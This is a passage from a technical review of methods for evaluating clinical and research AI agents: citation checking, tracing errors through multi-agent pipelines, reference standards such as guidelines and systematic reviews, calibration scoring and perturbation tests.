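A certified claim may still be wrong because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, its source can be out of date. Their library combined a 2019 guideline on preventing heart disease with a 2026 guideline on cholesterol, so a claim could match the older text even after newer advice had replaced it.

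### Tracing numbers to the agent's tools

Many numbers in a clinical report come from the patient's record or a calculator. No paper can confirm these numbers, so the evaluator needs the agent's log. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that review patient records, logs every query so that evaluators can replay it and check whether the results support the report.

Finding the same number in the log isn't enough, because the report may misdescribe it. *NumTrace* (2026), which audits financial reports, keeps a fuller record for each number:

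- the exact place in the source where the number appears
- what the report presents it as, including whose it is, what it measures, its date and its unit
- what the number at that place really represents
- whether the agent copied it or calculated it, and from which inputs
- the first logged step whose output disagrees with the reference answer

Only the last item needs an answer key. Comparing the second item with the third would catch a report that presents an old creatinine result as current. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) applies similar tracing to research papers written by AI agents and compares the papers' numbers with the agents' result files.

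Checking a statement about a trend requires the whole series of results. *DIASENTINEL* (2026) describes a diabetes screening system that was tested with a report altered to say that a patient's fasting glucose was rising. The system compared this claim with the stored trend, which was stable, and showed the doctor the discrepancy.

Clinical notes are harder to check this way. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026) labels a value in a note as inconsistent if it conflicts with the record's tables or doesn't appear in them. But a blood pressure the patient measured at home may appear only in the note, so "conflicts with the record" and "not found in the record" should be separate verdicts.

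### Claims without a citation

A checker that looks only at cited sentences will skip much of a long report, because a writer may cite a trial once and then discuss its results for three paragraphs without citing it again. Han, Kim and colleagues designed *DEER* (2026), a benchmark of expert reports in 13 fields, to check those uncited claims as well.

DEER sorts claims into six types. Type A claims have their own citation. Types B and C don't, but their support appears elsewhere in the report. Types D to F are structural statements, claims that nobody could verify and claims with no identifiable support. For each sentence of types A to C, a language model lists the earlier sentences that it depends on. The sources to check are then:

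V(s) = C(s) ∪ C(r₁) ∪ C(r₂) ∪ …

Here C(s) is the set of citations attached to sentence *s*, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the earlier sentences. If one sentence reports a trial's result and cites the trial, and a later sentence says "this benefit was larger in women", the checker looks for the later claim in the same trial.

The GPT-5-mini version found about 92% of the claims in a human-annotated test set and judged accurately whether claims were supported, with an F1 score of up to 0.92. It was much worse at assigning claims to the six types (0.69). DEER doesn't check types D to F against sources, so a claim wrongly assigned to one of those types goes unchecked. An unsupported claim may also be the most important one in the report. Evaluators should therefore publish the number of claims in each type and read the unsupported claims themselves.

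DEER's scores also show that the quality of the writing is a poor guide to the quality of the evidence. GPT-5 with reasoning but no web search scored 8.06 out of 10 for format and style but 2.11 for the integrity of its information. With search, it scored 8.15 and 5.63.

### Finding the step where an error entered

A developer can't tell from a failed citation check alone what to fix. Many research systems divide the work among several agents. A searcher collects passages, a researcher turns them into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) trace a bad sentence back through this chain by comparing each agent's output with what that agent received, instead of with the original web pages.

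The procedure starts with a faulty sentence in the final report:

1. A language model looks for passages in the agent's input that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the error is a hallucination.
2. It removes passages that had no citation. If the remainder no longer supports the sentence, the agent relied on uncited input.
3. It checks the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the error is an uncited output.
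4. It keeps only the passages whose citations the sentence also carries. If these aren't enough, the citations are insufficient.
5. If the sentence passes every test, the procedure moves back to the agent that wrote the supporting passage and starts again. It stops when it finds an error or reaches an original document.

The team applied this to three open-source systems on general research questions. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 70.8% of the sampled sentences from the researcher component contained mistakes, compared with 30.9% of those from the orchestrator. Yet the orchestrator accounted for 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. About 31% of those errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation faults.

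This is partly because many of the researcher's notes never reach the report. The procedure also works backwards and stops at the first fault it finds, so if the researcher leaves out a citation and the orchestrator uses the note anyway, it attributes the error to the orchestrator. The 84.7% therefore reflects where a final check could have stopped the error, which isn't always where the error began.

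Hirsch and colleagues then told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation, and the share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.6%. Giving the orchestrator source excerpts instead of the researcher's notes raised the share to 69.7%. Each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so the gains are promising but uncertain. The tracing is also imperfect, as its error labels matched those of human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences.

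### Claims that lose their conditions

Splitting a sentence too finely can change its meaning. "Give amoxicillin unless the patient is allergic to penicillin" is sound advice, but "give amoxicillin" is dangerous for a patient with the allergy. "A because B" can also be wrong even when A and B are both true, since B may not be the reason for A. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature that guarantees a split will preserve the truth of the original.

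In *MedSNIP*, Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) measured how much splitting medical answers into atomic claims hurts the detection of false statements. They regrouped 5,755 atomic claims from 276 answers into 2,524 snippets that kept related clauses together, then had GPT-5.4 judge both versions. Its F1 score rose from 0.321 with atomic claims to 0.431 with snippets. Among snippets that joined several claims, the gain was largest for chains of causes and conditions.

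With larger units, a checker can miss one false detail among several true ones. Results also depend on how well the details are grouped. When a language model formed the snippets instead of people, Llama 3.3 70B did worse with them than with atomic claims.

Even 0.431 is a poor score for a safety check. Letting the checker search the web and PubMed barely improved its results when it had to judge nearly everything. In a separate test, its F1 score was 0.491 when it gave a plain verdict on every case. When it could set aside uncertain cases, it scored 0.552 on the 61% it judged, but a clinician would have to review the other 39%.

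The annotators also judged each snippet twice, once as a general medical statement and once for the patient in question. The verdicts differed for 124 snippets, or 4.9%. The error rate was 13.6% when snippets were judged as general statements and 10.5% when they were judged for the patient, which implies that about 100 of the 124 were wrong in general but right for the patient, and about 20 were the reverse. Checking claims only against the general literature would therefore reject some advice that suits the patient and approve some that could cause harm.

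### Sources the checker hasn't read

A checker often can't open the paper it needs. *Affinage* (2026), which summarises research on genes, could download the full text of only about 46% of the papers it cited. Reading full papers produced 16.2% more findings than reading abstracts. A judge saw no overall improvement in the summaries, but a citation check may depend on one detail that the abstract leaves out, such as a dose adjustment or a rare side effect.

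*DeepSciVerify* (2026) starts with the abstract and looks for the full text only if the abstract isn't enough to decide. Jeong's judges read only titles and abstracts, but repeating the check with the full text of 149 cases gave a similar wrong-paper rate, 16.1%.

If the source remains unavailable, the verdict should be "not checked". Suppose a report has 100 cited claims, and the checker confirms 60, rejects 10 and can't read the sources for 30. The support rate is between 60% and 90%. Leaving out the unread sources would give 86%, which is right only if paywalled papers support the claims that cite them as often as free ones do.

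### Omissions and misleading selections

Claim checking can't detect a missing warning, because there is no sentence to test. An agent can raise its claim precision by saying less. This matters because most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions. The instruction that improved AI-Q's citations could lead to more omissions in a clinical agent, which might drop a necessary warning because it couldn't find a source. Only a rubric of required content can reveal what is missing. Evaluators can build part of that rubric from the patient's record by listing every allergy, current drug and abnormal result, then deciding which ones the report should have mentioned.

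True claims can also mislead when combined. Suppose a report on a migraine drug accurately describes two small trials in which the drug reduced attacks, but leaves out a larger trial that found no benefit. Every claim is true and every citation supports its claim, but the reader will probably conclude that the drug works. *SoK* treats this as a limit of formal checking, because readers infer more than the sentences state.

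Research agents may be prone to citing evidence selectively. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation called DeepTRACE, in which agents often gave one-sided, overconfident answers to debated questions. The paper proposes measuring contradiction transparency, or whether a report shows where its evidence conflicts. To measure this properly, an evaluator has to search for studies the agent never cited. An evaluator can't check the advice to start the migraine drug against a single source, because the advice depends on how the agent weighed the trials it found and whether it missed any.

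## Judging whether the overall conclusion is correct

An agent can get every fact right and still reach the wrong conclusion, as the example of the migraine drug showed. This happens when it selects the wrong facts, gives them the wrong weight or relies on facts that don't apply to the patient. To detect these errors, an evaluator needs a standard to compare the conclusion with, and every available standard has its own gaps.

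### How true statements lead to a wrong answer

Omission is the simplest fault. A 74-year-old man has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. An agent lists his risk factors correctly, cites the right guideline and recommends a drug that prevents clotting. But it doesn't mention a letter in his record saying he had a brain bleed three weeks ago, and the bleed makes the drug dangerous for now.

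An agent can also weigh studies badly. Suppose three trials with 200 patients each found that a drug halved deaths, from 10% to 5%, while a trial with 6,000 patients found a death rate of 8% with or without it. Across all four trials, 8.2% of patients died without the drug and 7.7% with it, a difference that chance could easily explain, even though three of the four trials found a large benefit.

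Double-counting makes weak evidence look strong. Researchers may publish one trial as a conference abstract, a main paper and a two-year follow-up, and an agent may count these as three trials. Suppose the trial found 10 fewer relapses per 100 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 more to 22 fewer. Counting it three times narrows the interval by a factor of √3, to between 3 and 17 fewer, so an uncertain benefit looks established. The same problem arises in patients' records when doctors copy one colleague's guess about a penicillin allergy into ten later notes.

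A finding can also be sound but not apply to the patient in question. An agent might reassure a frail 84-year-old with heart failure about bowel surgery by quoting the complication rate from a trial of mostly healthy people in their sixties. In their study of major abdominal surgery, Ridgeon and colleagues report that older trials recruited more low-risk than high-risk patients. They warn that such trials may "expire", and that guidelines based on them may not fit today's patients.

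Every sentence in these four reports could pass a claim check. An evaluator can look for double-counting by comparing trial registration numbers, and for a mismatch between the patient and the trial by reading the trial's entry criteria. Omission and bad weighting are harder to see until someone independently works out what the conclusion should be.

| Reference standard | What agreement with it shows | What it leaves open |
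|---|---|---|
| Confirmed diagnosis | The agent named the patient's disease | Whether the evidence at the time justified that answer, and whether the treatment plan was right |
| Expert consensus on the record | The agent read the record as specialists do | Mistakes the experts share, and facts missing from the record |
| Published guideline | The output matches accepted advice | Whether the advice is current and suits this patient |
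| Completed systematic review | The agent reached the same result from the research | Whether the reviewers missed studies or copied data wrongly |

### A confirmed diagnosis

*MEDSYN* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 452 difficult published cases with a known final diagnosis. Eighteen models that can read images listed the possible diagnoses and, in a separate task, chose the final one from a set of options. Two senior physicians did both tasks for the 398 English-language cases.

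| | Listed the right diagnosis | Chose the right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Senior physicians | 77.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.6% | 60.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.9% | 64.6% |

The models generated the right answer more often than the physicians but selected it less often. The team interprets this as a failure to synthesise different kinds of evidence. But when experts' written findings replaced the images, GPT-5.2 chose correctly in 75.1% of cases, more often than the physicians had, so much of the gap probably came from misreading scans and slides, not from combining the findings badly. The wrong options may also have been harder for models than for physicians, because the team took them from a list generated by GPT-5 and then removed clues that models could exploit.

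A kind of perturbation test also gave more direct evidence of bad weighting. Three small models chose correctly more often when the team deleted the patient's history and examination findings.

A confirmed diagnosis is the hardest standard to dispute, but it exists mainly for solved cases. Chen, Liu and colleagues excluded any case in which a clinician had too little evidence to confirm the answer. This standard also judges the agent on information it may not have had. If a patient's chest pain has a rare cause that only a later scan could reveal, an agent that named the common cause and ordered the scan did its job well but gets no credit for the diagnosis.

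### Expert consensus on the record

Multiple myeloma is a bone marrow cancer that doctors may treat for many years with one drug combination after another. *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well an agent could answer questions about these long histories. The team asked five questions about each of 100 patients from a Munich hospital. Two oncologists answered every question independently, and a senior haematologist settled their disagreements. The team dropped 31 questions that the experts couldn't answer from the record, which left 469.

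The questions had three levels of difficulty. The simplest required only one document, such as checking whether the patient was taking a certain drug. The middle level required combining several documents or dates. The hardest required applying a clinical rule to the whole history, such as deciding whether the patient qualified for CAR-T-cell therapy, a treatment with modified immune cells.

The agent could search reports, look up laboratory values and run staging calculators. It also had 42 sets of written instructions, called "skills", for tasks such as reconstructing past treatment. In the "full context" comparison, the same language model received as much of the record as would fit in its input. The agent matched the experts on 80.1% of the questions, and the full-context version matched them on 75.8%. Both scores include partial credit for incomplete lists. Over ten runs, the agent's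 overall score had a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points.

| | One document | Several documents or dates | Clinical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 200 | 179 | 90 |
| The two oncologists agreed at first | 83.3% | 74.6% | 61.4% |
| Full context matched the consensus | 85.0% | 75.7% | 55.7% |
| Agent matched the consensus | 86.5% | 79.7% | 66.9% |
| Agent made a decisive error | 7.0% | 6.7% | 7.8% |
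| Agent's different answer was defensible, or the reference was wrong | 6.0% | 10.1% | 22.2% |

The last two rows come from one slightly below-average run, in which the haematologist reviewed all 115 answers that differed from the consensus. From the simplest questions to the hardest, the agent's agreement with the experts fell by almost 20 points, but its rate of decisive errors barely changed. Minor errors became somewhat more common, but the biggest increase was in questions where the agent's answer was as defensible as the experts' or where the experts were wrong. A low score on hard synthesis questions therefore partly reflects how few of them have a single right answer.

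This breakdown is based on small numbers, with only seven decisive errors at the hardest level. The same haematologist drafted the questions, settled the disagreements and classified the errors. A second doctor reclassified 46 of the answers and agreed fairly well with the haematologist (kappa 0.67).

The team compares the agent's error rate of 12.2% with the 13.6% of questions on which the two oncologists disagreed, either because one made an error or because their opinions really differed. This comparison is too favorable to the agent. If only one of the two oncologists was wrong each time, a single oncologist's error rate would be nearer 7%, not counting mistakes that both made. The agent's errors were also more serious, since 33 of the 57 could have changed treatment, compared with 12 of the oncologists' 64 disagreements.

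The study also provides rare evidence on whether answers with good citations are correct. Reviewers checked the sources for 96 of the agent's answers, 48 that matched the consensus and 48 that didn't. The sources fully supported all the matching answers, but also 26 of the others. If the sample was typical, about 21 of the 48 non-matching answers were defensible or exposed a mistake in the reference. Even if all 21 were among the 26 with full support, that would leave about five answers that were wrong despite it.

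Some of the agent's success may come from having access to the experts' conventions. When documents conflicted, the oncologists had instructions to prefer the most recent one, and the agent's library contained the same rule. A simpler search system with the same library scored 79.0%, which is not significantly different from the agent's score. The agent's clearest advantage was on the longest records, where it scored 76.9% against 61.8% for full context, but that group had only ten patients.

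### Scores that fall with each reasoning step

*Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (Basu, 2026) measured difficulty more directly by counting the reasoning steps each question requires. The 301 questions came from clinicians and concerned real patients' records. Looking up an allergy list takes one step, deciding whether a patient qualifies for extra breast cancer screening takes three, and summarising every specialist's advice takes at least four.

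| Steps | Questions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 30.6% | 37.8% | 37.8% |
| 2 | 46 | 28.3% | 26.1% | 28.3% |
| 3 | 42 | 21.4% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| 4 or more | 102 | 17.6% | 14.7% | 23.5% |

Each additional step cut Claude's odds of a correct answer by 28%. Letting it reason at length before answering didn't significantly change this trend.

The scores are low even for single facts, probably in part because each model saw only 8,000 characters of the record and couldn't search the rest. They don't show how well an agent with full access would do. Basu argues that the short excerpts can't explain why accuracy falls with the number of steps, since excerpts for the harder questions were more likely to contain relevant material. But an excerpt counted as relevant if it shared at least one meaningful word with the reference answer. Basu has more convincing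 evidence in the test that gave Claude excerpts four times as long, where accuracy still fell with the number of steps.

Scores also depended heavily on how strict the grader was. Two physicians marked the same 100 answers, and the lenient one accepted 26 while the strict one accepted 13 (kappa 0.56). They differed mainly over partial answers. In one case, a patient needed five cancer screening recommendations and the model gave one, and only the lenient physician gave credit for it. The LLM judge that scored the whole study agreed almost perfectly with the strict physician (kappa 0.96) and only moderately with the lenient one (0.57).

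The strict standard may also have affected the trend, because questions with more steps tend to have answers with more parts, which gives a model more chances to leave something out and fail. Claude left something out of 52% of its answers to one-step questions and 73% of its answers to the longest ones. Scoring each part separately would help show whether models reason worse on longer questions or only answer them less completely.

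### A published guideline

When a question is about a disease rather than one patient, evaluators can compare the agent's report with a guideline. *MedProbeBench* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) asked 17 AI systems to write a full chapter with citations on each of 50 tumours, given only the tumour's name and a list of section headings. The reference was the matching chapter in the World Health Organization's *Classification of Tumours*. A language model split the reference chapters into 5,133 claims, of which 2,203 carried a citation.

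GPT-4.1 scores each report in two ways. The quality score is a weighted average of marks for coverage, insight into disease mechanisms, adherence to medical standards and usefulness. The evidence score is a weighted average of three further measures:

- task success = reference claims that appear in the report ÷ all reference claims
- search effectiveness = 0.6 × recall + 0.4 × quantity
- factual consistency = claims whose cited source passes the judge's check ÷ claims with a source that has a web address

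In the search formula, recall is the share of the reference chapter's sources that the report also cites. Quantity is the number of sources in the report divided by the number in the reference chapter, capped at 1. The published results imply that the overall score is 30% quality and 70% evidence.

The best system, MiroThinker-v1.5-pro, scored 0.631 overall, with 0.960 for factual consistency but only 0.452 for task success. A reader who checked the citations would have found almost no errors, even though the reports left out more than half of what the experts had included.

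The search formula wrongly rewards irrelevant citations. Suppose the reference chapter cites ten sources and the agent finds five of them. If it cites only those five, it scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.50. If it adds five irrelevant papers, it scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70. An agent that cites ten irrelevant papers and none of the chapter's sources still scores 0.40.

As a result, the published search scores are hard to interpret. MiroThinker-v1.5-pro scored 0.496. It could have found half of the reference sources and cited nothing else, or found 16% of them and cited many others. Judging from the published results, the search score makes up about 15% of the overall score, so a gain of 0.20 from padding would add about 0.03 overall, which is more than the 0.017 between the two leading systems. Dropping the quantity term and reporting the share of cited sources that were relevant would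 fix this.

The consistency measure also has two definitions. In the main text, a source passes if its topic is the same as the claim's or closely related, but the judge's prompt requires evidence for the claim itself. Three experts checked 200 of the judge's verdicts by the stricter definition and mostly agreed with them (kappa 0.79), which suggests that the scores are better interpreted using the prompt's definition.

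A more basic problem is that the quality score treats the reference as perfect. Under the judge's prompt, the WHO chapter scores 10 out of 10, and a report loses points for every weakness or omission compared with it but can't gain any for being better. The WHO volume on digestive tumours dates from 2019, so an agent that correctly describes a later discovery gets no credit, and a strict judge might even deduct points for the difference.

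The tumour chapters are also a narrow test of clinical advice, because only 100 of their 5,133 claims concern treatment. The systems reproduced an average of 19.2% of those claims, which Liu and colleagues describe as low accuracy. The figure measures the share of the WHO's treatment claims that appeared in the reports, not the share of the systems' own treatment claims that were correct.

### A completed systematic review

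In a systematic review, researchers search for every study on a question, select those that meet set criteria and often pool the results in a meta-analysis. Reviews by Cochrane, an international research network, are particularly well regarded, so they seem a natural source of correct answers for testing an agent that synthesises research.

*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, 2025) tested this with otto-SR, a system of language models that screens articles and extracts their data. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, the system used GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, and its developers had not released it as of 2026. In a conference abstract from May 2026, Cao reports that otto-SR reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews in two days after screening 146,276 citations.

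The original Cochrane reviews included 64 eligible studies, and otto-SR found 114. If those 114 included all of the original 64, an evaluator who treated the Cochrane reviews as complete would count the other 50 as mistakes and give otto-SR a precision of 56%. But according to the revised abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, two people reviewed every discrepancy, so most of those 50 were presumably eligible. After these checks, the pooled result became statistically significant in two reviews and lost its significance in one.

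Otto-SR found nearly twice as many studies as the Cochrane authors did, but it also updated the reviews, so some of the extra studies must have appeared after the original searches. The abstracts don't separate these from studies that the Cochrane authors missed. This matters for scoring because only the missed studies are errors in the reference, and the newer ones just make it out of date.

The same problem affects another of otto-SR's results. In a test on 32,357 citations from five other reviews, it identified 96.7% of the eligible articles, compared with 81.7% for human researchers. The answer key was the original reviewers' selection, so if they had wrongly rejected a study, a system that correctly accepted it would be marked wrong.

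Human reviewers can't always reproduce one another's work either. In *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* (2026), Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues had experienced researchers repeat the main meta-analysis from each of ten reviews without seeing its results. In eight of the ten, the pooled estimate or the width of its confidence interval differed from the original by more than 10%. Five still differed after the team resolved the discrepancies it could, including the replicators' own errors.

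Most of these differences were harmless. Only one of the ten blinded replications changed the direction or statistical significance of a result, and none did after the corrections. But the team chose clearly reported reviews with small meta-analyses. It also gave the replicators the articles to assess, so they couldn't discover studies that the original reviewers had never found. Hamilton and colleagues also cite a less reassuring study, in which Ford and colleagues examined eight reviews on irritable bowel syndrome. Six of the reviews had missed 22 eligible trials in total, and correcting the errors in all eight reversed the statistical significance of 4 of 16 meta-analyses.

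Evaluators should compare conclusions as well as lists of studies. An agent that misses two tiny trials but gets the same pooled estimate has done better than one that finds every trial but reverses a result when copying the data. A change in statistical significance doesn't always mean the conclusion has changed, because a small shift can push a result across the threshold but barely change the likely benefit.

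### When the reference is wrong

Grading an agent against an answer key can't show that the agent is more accurate than the key. If 10% of the reference answers are wrong, an agent that gets everything right scores 90%, while one that matches the key, mistakes included, scores 100%. This is a serious risk when the agent learned from the same guidelines and reviews that the evaluator uses to grade it.

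The usual remedy is to have experts review the cases in which the agent and the reference disagree. Moll and colleagues found 11 errors in their reference this way, along with 39 cases in which both answers were acceptable or the evidence was ambiguous. But reviewing only the disagreements can make an agent look too good, as this constructed example with 1,000 questions shows:

| Agent | Reference | Questions |
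|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 880 |
| Right | Wrong | 70 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 |
| Wrong | Wrong in the same way | 30 |

The agent matches the reference on 910 of 1,000 questions, so its raw score is 91%. A review of the 90 disagreements finds that the agent is right on 70 of them, which raises its score to 98%. Its true accuracy is 95%, because the agent and the reference make the same mistake on 30 questions, and the review didn't cover matching answers. If experts also reviewed a random 100 of the 910 matching answers, they would expect to find about three errors and could use that rate to correct the estimate.

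The experts should do these reviews blind, especially if they wrote the reference. Each reference answer also needs a date, so that an evaluator can score the agent twice, once against the evidence available on that date and once against current evidence. An agent that reproduces a 2019 conclusion may pass the first test but be unsafe to use today.

### Questions without a settled answer

Sometimes no reference exists because nobody knows the answer. An evaluator can still check whether the agent reports that the answer is unknown, as OpenBioRQ's checklist does. The 31 questions that Moll and colleagues dropped would have made a useful test, because the experts had searched the record and couldn't establish the answers. A confident reply from the agent would have been a warning sign.

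Ordinary accuracy scores discourage agents from admitting uncertainty, because declining to answer scores no higher than a wrong answer. When Basu made Claude work through four explicit steps, including quoting the relevant entries, its accuracy fell from 24.6% to 19.3%. But the share of responses the judge classified as invented facts fell from 9.6% to 0.3%, while the share that omitted the answer or declined to give it rose from 58.8% to 76.1%.

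Whether this was an improvement depends on how harmful a wrong statement is. Invented facts and reasoning errors together made up about 16.6% of the original answers and 4.3% to 4.6% of the stepwise ones. If a correct answer earns one point, an omission earns nothing and a wrong statement loses one, the original method scores about 8 per 100 questions and the stepwise method about 15. Basu considers the change safer, since a doctor who sees a gap can check the record. That holds only if the doctor notices the gap, and omissions in a fluent summary are often hard to spot.

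An agent can also state how confident it is. It is well calibrated if about 70% of the conclusions to which it assigns a 70% probability turn out to be true. The Brier score is a common way to measure this:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the agent's stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the conclusion proves true and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an agent makes ten predictions about treatments and six come true. If it was 90% confident each time, it scores (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.33. Its overconfidence makes this worse than the 0.25 it would score by saying 50% every time. If it was 60% confident each time, it scores 0.24.

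Besides calibration, evaluators should check whether the treatments the agent rated more highly succeeded more often. An agent that said 60% about all ten treatments would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help a doctor choose among them.

Scoring a probability requires an outcome, and for an open question this means waiting for new evidence. The evaluator can save the agent's conclusion with its date and sources, then score it when the results of a large trial are published. A faster method is to limit the agent to research published before a past date and compare its conclusion with the results of a later trial. Those results must have been published after the model's training data ends, because otherwise the model may reproduce them from that data. Updated Cochrane reviews would suit this method well if they listed which studies were new.

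It takes dozens of predictions, fixed in advance and scored whatever the result, to tell an agent's good judgment from luck. One later trial isn't enough. If the evidence in 2026 favours a drug and the agent gives it a 70% chance of working, a negative trial in 2028 doesn't make that a bad judgment, and another agent that was certain the drug would fail might have been lucky.

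## Testing whether the conclusion depends on the right evidence

A reference standard shows whether a conclusion is right for the case as written, but not which evidence the conclusion depends on. An agent that never checks allergies and recommends amoxicillin for every bacterial throat infection will still be right about most patients. An evaluator can find out what evidence the agent uses by editing the record and running the agent again.

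### Changing one fact at a time

In a perturbation test, the evaluator changes one fact in a case and compares the new output with the old one. A good test includes both changes that should alter the conclusion and changes that should not.

Suppose a 30-year-old accountant has a confirmed streptococcal throat infection and no allergies, so amoxicillin is a standard choice. The first edit adds a severe allergic reaction to penicillin, which rules out amoxicillin and makes azithromycin a reasonable alternative. The second edit changes only the occupation in the original case, from accountant to librarian.

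| | Original case | Penicillin allergy added | Job changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Amoxicillin | Azithromycin | Amoxicillin |
| Agent B | Amoxicillin | Amoxicillin | Amoxicillin |
| Agent C | Amoxicillin | Azithromycin | Azithromycin |

All three agents get the original case right, but only Agent A responds correctly to both edits. Agent B still scores 90% for accuracy if one in ten test patients has the allergy. An evaluator who tried only the first edit would give Agent C full marks, although it changes the drug for no good reason.

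Over many cases, the evaluator can report two rates:

- *correct response rate* = relevant edits after which the conclusion changed as expected ÷ all relevant edits
- *false change rate* = irrelevant edits after which the conclusion changed ÷ all irrelevant edits

The false change rate needs a baseline, because an agent's answer can change even when the case hasn't. If the recommended drug changes in 6% of reruns of the same case and in 7% of runs with an irrelevant edit, the edits probably made little difference.

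The same method would expose the error in the enoxaparin case without anyone reading the agent's log. Changing this morning's creatinine from 1.8 to 0.8 should raise the dose to 60 mg twice a day, but the faulty agent already recommends that dose, so its answer stays the same. Changing the seven-month-old result from 0.8 to 1.8 should have no effect, but the faulty agent halves the daily dose. Together, the two responses show that the agent is using the old result instead of this morning's.

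The evaluator should write down the expected response to each edit before running the agent, and should change the fact everywhere it appears. If the allergy list now mentions penicillin but an old note says the patient took amoxicillin without trouble, an agent can sensibly question the allergy. Supposedly irrelevant details can also matter. For example, a job in a nursery could affect advice about when to return to work. Specialists should therefore choose the irrelevant edits, as they did for NOHARM.

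### The Causal Sensitivity Score

*Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (Turk, 2026) tested only edits that should change the advice. It used 224 cases from tumour boards, the meetings where specialists agree on cancer treatment. Expert oncologists settled the recommended treatments in two rounds.

Turk wrote 12 kinds of edit and pre-registered them, which means fixing the expected change and the scoring rule before running any model. One edit turns a HER2-positive breast or stomach cancer into a HER2-negative one. Drugs such as trastuzumab target the HER2 protein, so the model should stop recommending them. It scores 1 if it drops them all, 0.5 if it drops some or only hedges in its explanation, and 0 if it changes nothing. An LLM judge compares the advice before and after each edit. The Causal Sensitivity Score (CSS) is the average:

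CSS = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) ÷ n

Here *s* is the score for one edit to one case, and *n* is the number of such pairs. The six models responded far better to some edits than to others:

| Edit | Pairs scored | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a biomarker result, such as HER2 | 129 | 0.326 | 0.523 |
| Add an earlier treatment that failed | 269 | 0.582 | 0.868 |
| Delete all mentions of a biomarker | 80 | 0.225 | 0.406 |
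| Add or remove past surgery | 306 | 0.039 | 0.172 |

Five other pairs changed the stage of the cancer, which is too few to interpret.

Turk compared CSS with the Consensus Match Score (CMS), which mostly measures coverage, or how many of the oncologists' agreed treatments the advice includes. Smaller parts of the score are for avoiding treatments the oncologists rejected and for making sensible additions. A model that recommends the same chemotherapy for every pancreatic cancer gets full credit for coverage whenever the oncologists chose that chemotherapy. The last column below shows CSS recalculated so that the four main groups of edits count equally.

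| Model | CMS | CSS | CSS, equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.610 | 0.427 | 0.443 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.595 | 0.432 | 0.432 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.575 | 0.394 | 0.383 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.575 | 0.309 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.548 | 0.439 | 0.427 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.480 | 0.473 | 0.440 |

Turk emphasises that CMS and CSS rank the models in nearly opposite orders, with a rank correlation of −0.49. With only six models, a correlation that strong could easily arise by chance (p = 0.36). The correlation also depends on the mix of edits. Surgery and failed treatments make up almost three quarters of the pairs, and Grok did best on both. When the edit groups are weighted equally, GPT-5 leads on both measures and the correlation becomes about +0.26. So the study doesn't show that models with better coverage respond worse to changes.

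Coverage can hide a difference in responsiveness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had the same CMS, but when Turk added a failed treatment to the record, Sonnet scored 0.766 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.582. Part of that gap may come from the judges, because GPT-5.4 judged the other models while Claude Opus 4.7, a stricter judge, assessed GPT-5.4. When Opus judged every model, GPT-5.4 still came last, but its overall score was only 0.027 below Sonnet's, compared with 0.085 before.

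Three medical professionals scored 100 of the responses without knowing which model had written them or what the judge had decided. The judge matched their majority on 69 (kappa 0.46). For surgery edits, kappa was only 0.16, although the judge's average score (0.10) was almost identical to the professionals' (0.09). The judge is therefore more trustworthy for a group average than for a verdict on one case.

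The professionals also found fault with the edits themselves. Of the 100 cases, 37 were flagged as medically incoherent by at least one professional, including 29 of the 49 surgery edits. Some edits had added a curative operation to the record of a patient whose cancer had already spread, and a model that sensibly ignored the added operation scored 0. Other edits deleted an operation but could leave a note elsewhere describing the patient as "post-op". Turk calls the low surgery scores a universal safety blind spot and reports that they persist among the coherent edits, but only 20 coherent surgery edits remain across all six models. Turk also wrote the edits and scoring rules without independent clinical review. The surgery result justifies running a better test, but it is too weak to establish that the models share a failure.

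Turk repeated up to 100 surgery edits per model in an agent setting, where each model had to open the patient's chart one section at a time. Sonnet's score rose from 0.070 to 0.273, while GPT-5.4's stayed at 0.050. All six models made roughly seven to eight tool calls per case and opened the procedures section about equally often, so an evaluator who measured only retrieval would have rated them much the same.

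### Right answers without the evidence

Deleting evidence is a simpler test than replacing it. If a question depends on a scan and the model gives the same answer without the scan, the answer probably came from somewhere else.

Gu (2025) used this kind of stress test on leading models and found that they could often guess the right answer with key inputs removed. Slight changes to the prompt could also make them switch answers, and some of their explanations were convincing but wrong. According to Patient Safety Learning's summary, *The illusion of readiness* (2025), the tests covered six flagship models of the GPT-5 generation and six widely used medical benchmarks. Clinicians helped to assess the benchmarks and found that they measure quite different things, though developers often treat their scores as interchangeable.

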